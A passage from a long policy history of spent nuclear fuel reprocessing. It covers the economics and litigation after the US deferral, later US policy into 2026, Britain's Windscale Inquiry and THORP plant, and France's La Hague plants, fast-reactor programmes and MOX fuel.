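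The NRC never resumed the licensing proceedings after Reagan's announcement, and Allied-General never asked it to. In March 1983 the partnership sued the government for $500 million, arguing that the refusal to consider its licence had in effect confiscated the plant. For the purposes of the case, the government accepted that it had used domestic reprocessing as a "bargaining chip" in diplomacy. Judge Yannello still dismissed the claim. He ruled that it was premature without a final decision on the licence, and that the owners had built the plant under a law that already allowed the government to refuse one on security grounds. In February 1988 an appeals court agreed that the government owed them nothing.

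A supplier fared no better. *NL Industries, Inc. v. United States* (Nichols, 1988) concerned a company that had built an elaborate transport fleet to bring spent fuel to Barnwell and then had no use for it. Private companies bore most of the cost of the US deferral. This kept the government's costs low, but it also gave investors a good reason to stay away when the policy changed back.

### The uranium price at which reprocessing pays

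Reprocessing saves a utility some fresh uranium, but the utility has to pay for the chemical separation and for more expensive fuel fabrication. The break-even uranium price is the price at which the saving exactly covers the extra cost. Above it, recycling is cheaper. Below it, the utility should buy new uranium and store its spent fuel. For each kilogram of spent fuel:

**Break-even price = (R + M − E − D) ÷ U**

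- R is the cost of reprocessing the fuel and disposing of the resulting waste.
- M is the extra cost of making MOX instead of ordinary fuel.
- E is the saving on enrichment.
- D is what the utility would otherwise have spent on storing and disposing of the spent fuel.
- U is the amount of natural uranium that the recovered material replaces.

Stucker cites a study which found that uranium prices would have to double before reprocessing broke even, which means the uranium saved was worth only half the net extra cost. Uranium sold for about $25 a pound in 1981, so the break-even price would have been about $50. Instead, the price fell to about $10 by the early 1990s, because utilities were cancelling reactors and this left too much uranium on the market.

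Even at a high uranium price, reprocessing would have saved little. Stucker reports a potential saving of 2.5% on the cost of generating electricity. That figure must be for a uranium price above break-even, since at break-even the saving is zero. According to Rossin's *U.S. Policy on Spent Fuel Reprocessing*, fuel made up about a quarter of generating costs, and generation made up less than half of what the customer paid. A 2.5% saving on generation would therefore have cut the fuel bill by about 10%, but the customer's bill by less than 1.25%.

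Rossin, who ran the Energy Department's nuclear office in 1986 and 1987, disputes the pessimism about the economics of recycling. He writes that most of the computer analyses behind the Ford and Carter decisions showed recycling breaking even or coming out slightly ahead. His account is compatible with Stucker's figure if the earlier studies assumed higher uranium prices, as forecasters in the mid-1970s generally did.

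Rossin's better argument is that utilities wanted reprocessing mainly to get rid of their waste and to supply plutonium for future breeders, rather than to save on fuel. If a utility has nowhere to put its spent fuel, D becomes large and the break-even price falls. But reprocessing would have left utilities with highly radioactive waste that also had nowhere to go, so they would have gained much less than Rossin implies until the government opened a repository. The plutonium would also have had value as breeder fuel only if someone built breeders.

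### Did the policy damage American nuclear power?

Rossin argues that the United States lost its technological lead and its influence with allies because of the deferral. He says three years of uncertainty ended the prospects for private investment in the fuel cycle, and that without reprocessing the industry could not show the public that it had a way to deal with its waste. The United States could have reprocessed fuel for other countries, as Britain and France did, leaving fewer reasons to build plants in unstable regions. It could also have been turning surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel by the 1990s. He thinks investors, not the government, should have decided whether the financial risk was worth taking.

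Rossin also disputes a calculation by economists advising Carter that a delay of 10, 20 or even 30 years would make little difference to the economy over a century. He argues that they discounted future costs and benefits so heavily that losses decades later had little effect on the result.

Tom Clements, who directs a group that monitors the Savannah River site, takes the opposite view. In *Thank you, Jimmy Carter, for your monumental environmental and non-proliferation decision* (2024), he argues that without the deferral South Carolina might now hold huge quantities of commercial nuclear waste and separated plutonium. The state had reason to worry, because by 1982 military reprocessing next to Barnwell had already produced 22 million gallons of highly radioactive liquid waste. The closed commercial plant at West Valley had left New York with 600,000 gallons of such waste and a billion-dollar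 clean-up. A third commercial plant, at Morris, Illinois, never ran because of faulty design and construction.

The evidence favours Clements on the economics. West Valley and Morris failed before 1977, and Barnwell was behind schedule. Rossin himself says that American utilities had already gone from ordering reactors to cancelling them. Without Carter's deferral, Barnwell might have opened in the early 1980s, but there would have been a glut of uranium, no breeder reactors to supply, and $710 million still to raise. The plant would probably have needed a large subsidy to survive.

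Rossin is more convincing about policy uncertainty. Two presidents interrupted a licensing process that the government had encouraged private firms to enter, and utilities cited unreliable policy as one reason for turning down Barnwell. The deferral probably made later investment harder, but that does not show the investment would have been profitable.

### Military reprocessing and later presidents

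Carter's deferral did not apply to weapons, and the government went on separating plutonium for bombs at Savannah River, within a few miles of the idle commercial plant, and at other federal sites. By 1990 it had shut down all the reactors that made plutonium for weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. President George H. W. Bush formally halted weapons reprocessing in July 1992, and that December the energy secretary announced the permanent closure of the reprocessing plant at Hanford, Washington. For years after the deferral, the United States asked other countries to do without separated plutonium while separating more for its own arsenal, which foreign officials could cite as hypocrisy.

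In one commercial case in 1992, Bush also went further than the old policy by blocking a New York utility from sending a closed reactor's lightly used fuel to France for reprocessing.

In September 1993 President Bill Clinton's administration declared that the United States "does not encourage the civil use of plutonium" and therefore does not itself reprocess plutonium for either power or weapons. But it said it would keep its existing commitments on plutonium programmes in western Europe and Japan, which exempted the allies Carter had hoped to persuade.

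George W. Bush's administration tried to bring reprocessing back. In 2006 it announced that it would work toward demonstrating a new separation process, and in 2007 it chose four industrial groups to share up to $16 million for studies. The effort produced no commercial plant. In December 2024 the Biden administration was still funding research, releasing $10 million for recycling technologies. Carter's policy formally lasted four and a half years, but no commercial reprocessing plant has run in the United States since West Valley stopped in 1972.

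### Federal policy in late 2026

The federal government now promotes reprocessing. On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed several executive orders on nuclear energy. In one of them he told the Energy Department to evaluate the reprocessing of spent fuel, stop most of its programme to dilute and bury surplus weapons plutonium, and offer that plutonium to industry as reactor fuel.

Spent Fuel (2026), a trade newsletter, links the orders to the department's plan for "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", regional sites that would bring together everything from enrichment to waste disposal. Reprocessing or recycling spent fuel is one of the campuses' main purposes, according to Nuclear News' *Five states named Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campus finalists* (2026). The department asked states for proposals in January 2026 and received 28 applications from 26 states.

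On 28 July the Department of Energy named Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho as finalists for its nuclear campuses. The states had agreed to accept nuclear waste from around the country in return for federal help, according to the Associated Press's *Utah is a finalist for Energy Department nuclear campus, including waste storage* (2026). The department's *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* advertised up to $50 billion in investment and nearly 25,000 jobs. However, the agreements the energy secretary signed with the five states were not binding, according to the law firm Orrick's *DOE Selects Five Finalist States for Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses* (2026).

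Private industry has also shown some interest in plutonium fuel. In August 2026 Newcleo, a company based in France, sent the NRC a plan for discussing a MOX factory in the United States, according to World Nuclear News' *Newcleo sets out plan for licensing of US MOX plant* (2026). The plan is a step towards a licence application but is not itself an application. A MOX factory uses already separated plutonium, so it could run without a new reprocessing plant if it had access to an existing stock.

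Licensing may be less of an obstacle to reprocessing now than it was for Barnwell. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved a laser uranium enrichment plant in Kentucky after a 16-month review, two months ahead of schedule (*NRC Licenses World’s First Commercial Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant*, 2026). But enrichment is a different technology with an established market, and a quick licence would not make reprocessing profitable.

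On 3 December 2026 the Energy Department chose Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma to begin drafting host agreements (Patel, 2026, *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks*). Even with a signed agreement, someone would still have to pay for a reprocessing plant and find customers for its plutonium, the point at which Barnwell's owners gave up in 1981.

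## Britain: the Windscale Inquiry and the THORP plant

Britain held a public inquiry into reprocessing while Carter's policy was still new. For 100 days between June and November 1977, witnesses in Whitehaven, on the coast of north-west England, argued over a plan by the state-owned company British Nuclear Fuels Limited (BNFL) to build a large reprocessing plant at nearby Windscale. The site, later renamed Sellafield, had separated plutonium since 1952, at first for bombs.

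Britain's oldest power reactors, the Magnox reactors, burned uranium metal. Their spent fuel corroded quickly in water, so BNFL had to reprocess it. The new plant, the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP), was for uranium oxide fuel from Britain's newer advanced gas-cooled reactors (AGRs) and from light-water reactors abroad. It would handle up to 1,200 tonnes a year, about twice what Britain needed, and foreign customers would use the rest.

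Britain began setting up the inquiry before Carter announced the US deferral on 7 April 1977. In September 1976 a royal commission warned against relying on plutonium for energy. Three months later Peter Shore, the environment secretary, announced that he would take the planning decision away from the local authority. By the time of Carter's announcement, Shore had appointed a High Court judge, Roger Parker, to run the inquiry, but there was still time for participants to debate the American decision there.

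Parker had to decide whether Britain should reprocess its oxide fuel, whether Windscale was the right place, and whether the plant should be big enough to take foreign fuel. He heard 146 witnesses and received about 1,500 documents (Parker, 1978, *The Windscale Inquiry*). Friends of the Earth, the environmental group that led the opposition, wanted a delay of at least ten years.

### How Parker handled the American argument

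Parker accepted that separated plutonium would shorten a country's path to a bomb. He thought reprocessing British fuel added nothing directly to this danger, since Britain already had nuclear weapons and plenty of plutonium. The risk came from returning plutonium to customers without nuclear weapons, such as Japan. Opponents also argued, much as Carter had, that if Britain went ahead, it would be hard to stop other countries from doing the same.

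Parker then turned to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Albert Wohlstetter, an American political scientist who testified for Friends of the Earth, argued that the treaty's ban on helping other states make nuclear weapons should cover anything a state could turn into a weapon without giving timely warning. This reading would ban exports of separated plutonium but allow exports of ordinary reactor fuel. Parker replied that nobody had read the treaty that way when Britain and the United States were exporting plutonium. Article III also lets countries export such material if the recipient accepts inspections, so the treaty could hardly forbid the same exports in another article.

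Parker went further than he needed to by arguing that the help promised in Article IV had to include reprocessing, because the governments that signed the treaty had expected nuclear power to run on plutonium eventually. In his view, a country with the technology would break the treaty if it would neither share it nor reprocess fuel for others. Walter Patterson, the leading witness for Friends of the Earth, conceded under questioning that denying plutonium to others went against the spirit of Article IV.

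Parker treated Carter's reassurances to the allies as evidence for the plant. Carter had told reporters that countries such as Japan and West Germany had "a perfect right to go ahead" with reprocessing, and Parker inferred that THORP would not conflict with American policy as long as Britain exported none of its plutonium. He admitted that Carter could not sensibly oppose exports of reprocessing plants while accepting exports of plutonium. But in September 1977, while the inquiry was still sitting, the US government allowed Japan to send 8.3 tonnes of spent fuel to Windscale because a power station had run out of storage. Wohlstetter had already accepted that there would be such cases and that the world needed a reliable plant somewhere, possibly in Britain.

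Parker's main argument was that THORP could not return any plutonium for at least ten years, but turning customers away would immediately give them a reason to build their own plants. Parker doubted that Carter's fuel guarantees would remove that reason, because a country that had just reversed its policy on plutonium might also go back on a promise to supply fuel. The State Department had worried about the same loss of trust in 1976.

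He then wrote that he could not assess whether the later risk from returned plutonium was greater than the immediate risk from refusing customers. The answer depended partly on how other countries were reacting, which was for the government to judge. Yet in the same paragraph he concluded that permission would have "a non-proliferating effect rather than the reverse", which he could not know without that assessment. The foreign reactions he cited came from Japan and the European Commission, which both already favoured reprocessing. He did not name any country that lacked a reprocessing plant and would build one if Britain refused it as a customer.

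Parker also suggested that, as a precaution, Britain could return plutonium only when a customer's reactor needed it, and only inside fuel rods that had been briefly irradiated so that their radiation would deter thieves. This would do less to stop a government that had its own reprocessing plant, and Japan had a small one.

### Waste, cost and the hurry to build

A British breeder programme would not have needed THORP, at least for a long time. Parker found that plutonium from Magnox fuel could supply a first commercial breeder and seven more. BNFL accepted that it could start reprocessing oxide fuel five years later than planned without harming such a programme.

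Parker wanted the plant built soon because of the waste. AGR fuel is clad in stainless steel, and tests during the inquiry found that corrosion could eat through the steel after three or four years in a storage pond. The tests used fuel from a small prototype reactor, which had thinner cladding than commercial reactor fuel. The scientist who presented them thought it wise to expect some leaks after five years unless operators treated the water differently. Parker concluded that long storage in ponds was imprudent and that Britain would have to reprocess the fuel eventually.

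From there Parker went straight to recommending that BNFL build the plant without delay. *Endless Trouble*, a history of THORP (Forwood, MacKerron and Walker, 2019), calls this an apparent non sequitur. That is a little unfair, because Parker argued that starting early would let operators learn on small quantities of fuel instead of having to build a larger plant in a hurry later. The weak step in his argument was the earlier claim that Britain would have to reprocess the fuel at all.

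The plant did not make sense simply as a source of fuel. By Parker's account, uranium would have to rise to about $80 a pound, more than twice its price at the time, before THORP broke even. The economic case depended on the cost of storing the fuel instead. BNFL estimated these costs for British electricity companies, after deducting £60,000 a tonne from the reprocessing costs for the uranium recovered:

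| Option | Net cost per tonne of spent fuel |
|---|---|
| Store it in ponds until 2036–37 | £150,000 |
| Reprocess it in THORP | £200,000 |
| Store it dry until 2036–37 | £225,000 |
| Reprocess it in a smaller plant, without new foreign customers | £255,000 |

THORP was cheaper than storage only if ponds were unsuitable and foreign customers shared the cost of the plant. BNFL also estimated that storing the fuel and reprocessing it later would cost £615,000 a tonne, which made THORP look cheap. But that comparison assumed that the fuel would eventually have to be reprocessed, which the opponents disputed.

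Peter Chapman, an energy researcher who testified for Friends of the Earth, thought the plant would pay only if uranium reached $60 a pound, BNFL won all the foreign orders it hoped for, and reactors used the plutonium within ten years. Even then, he thought it would pay only at a discount rate of 7%, below the 10% the Treasury used. He put operating costs at £123,000 a tonne, about five times BNFL's figure. Parker sided with BNFL, although nobody had cross-examined either side on its final calculations.

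### The votes in Parliament

Shore called Parker's report "cogent and persuasive". He could have approved the plant himself, but he let the House of Commons debate it first, on 22 March 1978. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, Shore told MPs that Britain's situation differed from America's because American fuel had a different cladding that lasted longer in storage, and because the United States probably had the world's largest concentration of natural uranium. British ministers found American restraint less persuasive because they thought the Americans were giving up less.

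David Owen, the foreign secretary, told MPs that the Carter administration wanted Britain to wait for the results of INFCE, the international study Carter had proposed. Owen thought 40 governments were unlikely to agree on whether reprocessing was necessary. Building work on the main plant would not start until late 1981 or 1982, so Britain could take account of the findings. In the meantime, he hoped to persuade the administration to accept the British view.

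Owen also said that Britain had no legal obligation to reprocess fuel for other countries. The government therefore accepted Parker's recommendation but rejected his reading of the treaty. Without a legal duty, the case for taking foreign fuel rested on the income it would bring and on the prediction that customers would otherwise build their own plants.

Leo Abse, a Labour MP, challenged that prediction. He asked how a novice country could get a plant just because Britain waited two years, when Britain itself needed a decade to build one. According to Hansard, Owen replied that some of the countries considering reprocessing, such as Japan, were not novices. That was a fair answer about an industrial ally, but it did not show that THORP would make any difference to a country like Pakistan, which had much less nuclear industry.

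Opponents forced a vote that evening on a motion to adjourn, which they lost by 56 to 186. Shore then issued an order granting planning permission, and on 15 May David Steel, the Liberal leader, asked the House to withdraw it. Hansard (1978) records that he compared THORP to Concorde, the supersonic airliner, whose estimated cost had risen from at most £170 million in 1962 to £1,137 million. He feared that Parliament would find THORP equally hard to stop once it had begun. He also argued that going ahead during INFCE would encourage other countries to follow, and that Owen's hopes of discouraging them could not be proved.

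Tony Benn, the energy secretary, answered that the case for Windscale was "solely an energy case". He called proliferation the most powerful argument against it and promised to return to the subject, but then did little more than mention the international talks and praise Carter for bringing nuclear matters back under political control. Steel lost the vote by 80 to 224.

The Conservative opposition supported the Labour government in both debates, and about three-quarters of the MPs who voted backed the plant each time. Carter's policy gave the plant's opponents some of their best arguments, which ministers had to answer in public, but it did not change the decision.

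### Selling reprocessing to Japan and Germany

BNFL first announced its plans for THORP in late 1974, and in March 1976 the government agreed that the company could take on more foreign work. Both came before Ford's and Carter's statements. The British dates therefore do not fit the account by Forwood and colleagues, who write that Britain and France saw an opportunity when the United States gave up reprocessing and planned their large plants in response.

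The American withdrawal did help BNFL sell its services. France was the only other country offering anything similar, so BNFL could insist on "cost-plus" contracts. Customers had to pay whatever the plant cost to run, plus a profit margin. In the March debate Shore had valued the expected Japanese contract at £200 million or more, and thought European contracts might bring in as much again. Carrying Japanese fuel to Britain and France could earn another £200 million to £250 million. (Washington still had to consent before Japan could send fuel of American origin.)

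BNFL planned to reprocess 7,000 tonnes of fuel in THORP's first ten years. Japan booked 2,673 tonnes and Germany 969, while Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors were to supply 2,158. Most of the rest was to come from Switzerland, Italy, Spain, Sweden and the Netherlands. The foreign customers paid for most of the construction. None of them was among the "sensitive countries" that had worried Ford's advisers, so THORP provides no evidence on whether having their fuel reprocessed abroad would have kept South Korea or Pakistan from wanting their own plants.

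### THORP from construction to closure

Construction of THORP started in 1984, four years after INFCE ended. By then BNFL had signed contracts with foreign utilities, and their governments had signed confidential agreements in support, so the project was hard to abandon, as Steel had warned. Ministers had told MPs in 1978 that there would be many chances to review it, but according to Forwood and colleagues, Parliament paid it no attention until the plant was finished.

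BNFL completed the plant in 1992 at a reported cost of £2.8 billion in 1989 prices, or about £7.8 billion in 2019 prices. At the inquiry it had given a capital cost of £97,000 per tonne of fuel, which implies about £580 million for the 6,000 tonnes it then expected to treat. By 1989 retail prices were about two and a half times their 1977 level, so THORP cost nearly twice the original estimate after inflation.

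Much of the reason for building THORP had disappeared before it opened. Britain was abandoning its breeder programme. In 1992 Scottish Nuclear, one of the two companies running British nuclear power stations, applied to build dry stores for its spent fuel. It expected dry storage to cost £45 million a year less than reprocessing. BNFL and the government put heavy pressure on the company to drop the plan, and it did. William Walker, who wrote the political half of *Endless Trouble*, recalls a trade department official telling him in 1993 that "it's sometimes right to do the wrong thing". The government approved the plant's operation that year, and THORP cut up its first spent fuel in March 1994.

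THORP treated 5,045 tonnes of spent fuel in its first ten years, short of its original target of 7,000. It reached that target about nine years late, after repeated equipment failures and a shortage of capacity to process its liquid waste.

The worst accident was discovered in April 2005. A broken pipe had leaked 83,000 litres of dissolved fuel into a sealed part of the plant, probably since the previous July. Workers had ignored instrument warnings, and investigators found that the workers believed a new plant could not leak. The pipe served one of the two tanks used to account for the material passing through, so the leak also supports the Office of Technology Assessment's doubts about relying on bookkeeping to detect missing plutonium. A court fined the operator £500,000. The damaged tank was never used again, which cut the plant's processing rate by about half.

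THORP stopped reprocessing in November 2018. It had treated about 9,500 tonnes of spent fuel, an average of roughly 400 tonnes a year in a plant designed to treat 1,200. BNFL had won no significant foreign business beyond its original contracts, and German customers had cancelled orders for 500 tonnes in 1995. Forwood and colleagues cite an official estimate of £3.7 billion for decommissioning.

### What happened to the plutonium

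THORP separated about 56 tonnes of plutonium, and Britain had trouble returning the foreign share. After protests over shipments of French-separated plutonium to Japan, London and Paris accepted that they could send plutonium back only as MOX fuel. BNFL therefore built a MOX factory at Sellafield with a capacity of 120 tonnes a year. The factory made 13.8 tonnes in total and lost about £2.2 billion before closing in 2011. An earlier pilot factory had closed after workers falsified quality records for fuel sent to Japan.

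Most of the foreign plutonium stayed at Sellafield. By 2017 Britain had taken ownership of 8.5 tonnes from European customers, and another 20.9 tonnes still belonged to Japan. Forwood and colleagues estimate a total civil stock of 140 tonnes at the end of British reprocessing, including the much larger amount from Magnox fuel. The IAEA's figure is 8 kg per bomb, so 140 tonnes is enough for 17,500 bombs.

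In 2011 the government said it preferred to turn the plutonium into MOX, but developers of new British reactors would not use it. In January 2025 the government decided instead to immobilise the British-owned plutonium in a solid form and eventually bury it.

### Did the reasons hold up?

Later events have weakened the claim that Britain could not safely store AGR fuel. When THORP closed, the plan was to keep about 5,400 tonnes of it in the plant's ponds, and then either leave it there or move it to dry storage. The scientist who reported the corrosion tests in 1977 had allowed that different water treatment might help. Parker recognised that more research could make longer storage possible, but saw little point in it because he was sure that Britain would eventually want to reprocess the fuel.

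The energy argument also failed, since Britain now intends to bury the plutonium it separated as a fuel. Parker did not claim to know how much energy Britain would need. He compared the money Britain might waste on THORP to an insurance premium, which can be worth paying even if nothing goes wrong. But he underestimated the premium, and waiting would have been cheaper insurance. Within the five years that BNFL said it could spare, Britain would have seen uranium prices fall instead of doubling. The Americans were asking for a delay of only about two years, until INFCE reported. Their doubts about the economics of plutonium were largely right but did not persuade the British government.

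The commercial results are harder to judge because nobody has published full accounts. THORP brought well-paid jobs to a poor region, and foreign customers paid much of its construction cost. BNFL had forecast a profit of £500 million over the first ten years. Forwood and colleagues think the plant most likely made an overall loss once the delays, repairs and clean-up are included. Harold Bolter, a former BNFL director, admitted that important numbers in the economic case had turned out to be wrong.

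Parker's prediction about proliferation was at best half right. In line with his prediction, West Germany eventually gave up its own commercial plant and relied on reprocessing abroad. But Japan, which sent more fuel to THORP than any other customer, still built a large plant at home. The opponents' fear that Britain would send large amounts of plutonium to countries without nuclear weapons did not come true either, but mainly because the MOX factory barely worked.

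## France: the La Hague plants and the fast reactor programme

In 1977 France had more to lose from the American policy than any other ally. It had little oil or coal, and after the 1973 oil embargo its government had committed the state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), to building large light-water reactors in series. Another state company, Cogema, had just taken over reprocessing at La Hague, on the Normandy coast. A month after Carter's announcement, the government authorised Superphénix, the largest breeder reactor anyone had tried to build.

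Superphénix and its successors were to run on plutonium that La Hague separated from EDF's spent fuel, so giving up reprocessing would have meant rewriting the national energy plan.

The weapons argument carried little weight for France, which already had the bomb. Its atomic energy commission, the CEA, paid for the first La Hague plant, UP2, equally from its civilian and military budgets. UP2 opened in 1966 and began reprocessing light-water fuel in 1976, a year before the deferral. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, which opposes reprocessing, writes that "elite technocrats" made French nuclear policy and that parliament did not interfere. Barnwell's owners, by contrast, had to deal with an independent regulator and the courts.

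### French suspicions of American motives

According to the State Department summary, the French had called reprocessing a vital necessity and asked that Carter's statement not appear hostile to nuclear energy. *Plutonium, proliferation, and the price of reprocessing* describes three French and British objections. Both governments distrusted American economic motives, thought the Americans had not proved that existing reactors were the best kind, and considered their own heavily guarded reprocessing plants the best safeguard against theft.

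The suspicion of a commercial motive was reasonable. The United States dominated uranium enrichment, and every tonne of plutonium fuel would replace enriched uranium that an American plant might have sold. Carter's seven decisions included expanding enrichment capacity for foreign customers. France had also been running a medium-sized breeder, Phénix, since 1973, while the Americans had not started building their Clinch River breeder. A worldwide pause would have held back a technology in which the French were ahead.

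But the American documents give this suspicion little support. Ford's advisers had treated lost business as a cost of restraint, and the State Department had worried about seeming to chase other suppliers' customers. The deferral then left Barnwell's owners with a plant they could not use and removed a competitor to France and Britain.

American officials also suspected the allies of commercial motives. In April 1977 the State Department wrote that many countries were reluctant to give up reprocessing and its "possible commercial advantage". This suspicion fits later events better, since France did profit from reprocessing foreign fuel. But exports cannot explain why France started reprocessing, because La Hague was already separating plutonium for French breeders before the US deferral.

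### How foreign customers paid for UP3

Cogema planned two large plants at La Hague. An enlarged UP2 would serve EDF, and a new plant, UP3, would reprocess light-water fuel for foreign electricity companies, especially in Japan and West Germany. These companies paid for UP3 through long-term contracts, as they did for Britain's THORP. They hoped to build their own breeders or had nowhere to put their spent fuel, and they could not reprocess it at home on that scale.

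This arrangement gave the United States some power over UP3. Washington could veto the reprocessing of American-supplied fuel from countries outside Euratom, the European nuclear community, but made exceptions for fuel moving within Euratom. Japanese and Swiss companies therefore needed American consent to use La Hague, while West German and Belgian companies faced fewer restrictions. Washington could have badly damaged UP3's business by refusing consent, but it did not use this power to stop the plant.

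From 1976 to 2013 La Hague reprocessed about 30,000 tonnes of light-water fuel, an average of roughly 800 tonnes a year, twice THORP's average. It separated about 290 tonnes of plutonium, of which about 100 tonnes belonged to foreign customers. The International Panel on Fissile Materials does not dispute that the plants worked.

Almost none of the foreign customers renewed their contracts, and UP3 now reprocesses French fuel. Those customers had paid to build the plant, so EDF could use it without having to recover its construction cost. This made it easier to continue reprocessing, but EDF still argued with the operator about the price. In January 2010 Areva, the state-controlled group that had absorbed Cogema, stopped moving spent fuel from EDF's power stations because the two companies had no contract. They settled within weeks.

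Areva, which then ran La Hague, lost €4.8 billion in 2014. It also built reactors and mined uranium, so the loss does not measure the performance of La Hague. Areva was broken up after what a member of the National Assembly called an industrial bankruptcy. Orano, which emerged from the break-up in 2017, now runs La Hague.

### Superphénix, ASTRID and the latest restart

Superphénix, at Creys-Malville on the Rhône east of Lyon, had an electrical output of 1,200 megawatts and was supposed to show that a breeder could work as an ordinary commercial power station. It joined the grid in 1986 and had sodium leaks and other faults. In about eleven years it generated less electricity than it could have made in one year at full power. Its defenders say that licensing disputes caused much of the idle time and that it ran well in 1996.

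In 1997 the government of Lionel Jospin, which included the Greens, decided to close the reactor. The Court of Accounts, the state auditor, had by then estimated the total cost, including dismantling, at about 60 billion francs (€9 billion). A second load of fuel, already made but never used, is still in a storage pool at the site and contains nearly 6 tonnes of plutonium.

France tried again with ASTRID, a smaller sodium-cooled prototype. A 2006 law called for it to start by 2020. In January 2014 an Areva director told a parliamentary committee that 2030 was more likely, and that France would not build the first of a commercial series until about 2040. A member of the nuclear safety authority objected that ASTRID would be no safer than the newest water-cooled reactors and so could not serve as the prototype of a new generation. The project had ended by 2020 without producing a reactor.

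In March 2025 the government's Nuclear Policy Council, headed by President Emmanuel Macron, ordered new work on fast reactors. A year later it approved a four-year study, with a decision on building the first reactor due around 2030 (World Nuclear News, *French ministerial council reiterates need for nuclear revival*). The aim is for France to stop importing uranium by 2100. The programme's director, appointed in April 2026, had left by September (Deye, *Le pilote du programme des réacteurs de 4e génération plie le camp*, 2026). On 8 December the council chose Marcoule, in southern France, as the site of the first reactor (World Nuclear News, *France launches second phase of EPR2 programme*, 2026).

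The dates are hard to reconcile with the technical planning. The Commission nationale d'évaluation, France's official reviewer of nuclear waste research, describes several CEA scenarios in its *Rapport d'évaluation n° 20* (2026). They assume that large fast reactors start to arrive in 2095 and make up the whole fleet only in 2165. On that schedule, France would probably still need imported uranium well after 2100. The commission suggests that France might move faster by skipping the intermediate step of recycling plutonium more than once in ordinary reactors.

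### Mixed-oxide fuel as a substitute for breeders

By the late 1980s La Hague was producing plutonium intended for breeder reactors that had not been built. In 1987 France began using the plutonium in ordinary reactors as a temporary measure until breeders arrived, and it still does.

The Melox factory at Marcoule mixes the plutonium with depleted uranium left over from enrichment. The resulting MOX contains 8.65% plutonium on average. EDF loads it into 22 of its older reactors, where it makes up 30% of the fuel. In a typical year each of these reactors takes 12 new MOX assemblies and 28 ordinary ones.

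This reduces France's uranium imports by about 10%, far less than the breeder programme was meant to achieve. Used MOX contains more plutonium than ordinary spent fuel, but a larger share of it is in isotopes that do not split readily in a light-water reactor. EDF therefore stores used MOX at La Hague for use in future fast reactors. In 2014 a National Assembly inquiry reported a consensus that the case for reprocessing largely depended on developing such reactors one day. The head of the CEA told parliament that unless France could recycle plutonium repeatedly, "the problem remains unresolved".

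French policy is to separate only as much plutonium as the reactors can use, but the stock grew steadily after 1987. On paper, 1,050 tonnes of spent fuel yield about 10.5 tonnes of plutonium, and 120 tonnes of MOX use about 10.4. At the end of 2013 France owned 60.2 tonnes of unirradiated plutonium, enough for about 7,500 bombs, and held another 17.9 tonnes for foreign customers, mostly Japanese. In 2005 an EDF director said the company kept about three years' supply for making MOX, which would account for only 30 tonnes of the French-owned stock. The rest included rejected MOX, the unused Superphénix fuel and plutonium that France had taken over from foreign owners.

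The stock has probably grown since. Melox changed to a different type of uranium powder, which caused production problems, and its output fell to 60 tonnes in 2022. At that rate it would use only about 5 tonnes of plutonium a year. A new workshop supplying the older type of powder helped raise output to 100 tonnes in 2025.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates that about two lorries a week carry separated plutonium 1,000 km from La Hague to Marcoule, each with around 100 kg of plutonium oxide, enough for about eleven bombs. In the late 1990s, *Confronting the Paradox in Plutonium Policies*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, proposed ending this traffic by having France and Britain stop reprocessing but keep making MOX until they had used up their existing plutonium. With 28 EDF reactors taking part, they could dispose of 150 tonnes in about 17 years. France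 kept the MOX programme but went on separating plutonium.

### What official studies found about the cost

A government review in 2000 found that MOX, including the reprocessing needed to obtain the plutonium, cost five times as much as the uranium fuel it replaced. If MOX makes up a tenth of EDF's fuel, this raises the total fuel bill by about 40%. *Plutonium for Energy?* (Kuperman 2018) reports that MOX has cost three to nine times as much as uranium fuel in the six countries that have used it commercially. Since 1996 EDF has valued its plutonium at zero in its accounts.

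The fivefold figure compares one fuel with another. A comparison with direct disposal would also have to count what France saves by not burying the fuel it reprocesses. The industry had already operated for decades by 2014, when the parliamentary inquiry found that France had no thorough cost-benefit assessment of reprocessing and MOX and suggested that the Court of Accounts prepare one.

The review of 2000 also bears on Carter's hope of convincing other countries that they did not need plutonium. By 2000 the French government had strong evidence from its own experts that plutonium fuel was expensive, but it did not change course. France had two large plants, a MOX factory and thousands of jobs to protect. As the director of EDF's fuel division put it, "Once an industrial policy has been decided, changing it becomes extremely costly." The same evidence might have mattered more in 1977, before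 UP3 existed, but the Americans could offer only a forecast then.

Before the 2012 presidential election, the Socialists and Greens agreed to convert the reprocessing and MOX plants to other work without cutting jobs. After the nuclear industry intervened, they added a clause saying that reprocessing would continue on a smaller scale. The Socialist candidate, François Hollande, won the presidency, and La Hague stayed open.

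### The French case for continuing

One argument for reprocessing is that its highly radioactive waste takes up less space than whole fuel assemblies would. La Hague removes the uranium and plutonium from spent fuel, leaving only a small fraction to be sealed in glass and buried. But reprocessing also creates other waste, including contaminated metal and equipment, and the used MOX will need burial too if fast reactors never arrive. The national waste agency concluded in 2005 that France could safely bury spent fuel without reprocessing it. The International Panel on Fissile Materials sees no overall benefit for waste management, and says that reprocessing plants release far more radioactivity into the air and water than power reactors do.

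Energy independence is a stronger argument now than it was ten years ago. France closed its last uranium mine in 1997 and imports all its natural uranium, about 7,000 to 8,000 tonnes a year. Niger, a former supplier, has in effect nationalised Orano's mining company there. The Commission nationale d'évaluation (2025) described sodium-cooled fast reactors as insurance against dependence, much as Parker had described THORP. France also has 352,000 tonnes of depleted uranium, which fast reactors could turn into enough fuel to last a very long time.

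Current recycling provides much less independence than this suggests. Most of what La Hague recovers is uranium, which has to be chemically converted and enriched again before France can reuse it. The only plant that can do the conversion is in Russia. EDF stopped using recovered uranium in 2013 because new uranium was cheap, resumed in 2023, and still sends it to Russia for conversion.

Uranium is also a small part of the cost of nuclear power. The commission puts it at €2 to €3 of the roughly €60 cost of a megawatt-hour, and says that France could use even the most expensive known deposits without greatly affecting the price of electricity. The danger is therefore an interruption in supply. France already keeps a large stockpile of ordinary uranium, which would protect against a temporary interruption. Fast reactors would be worth their cost only if an interruption lasted for decades or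 uranium became scarce worldwide.

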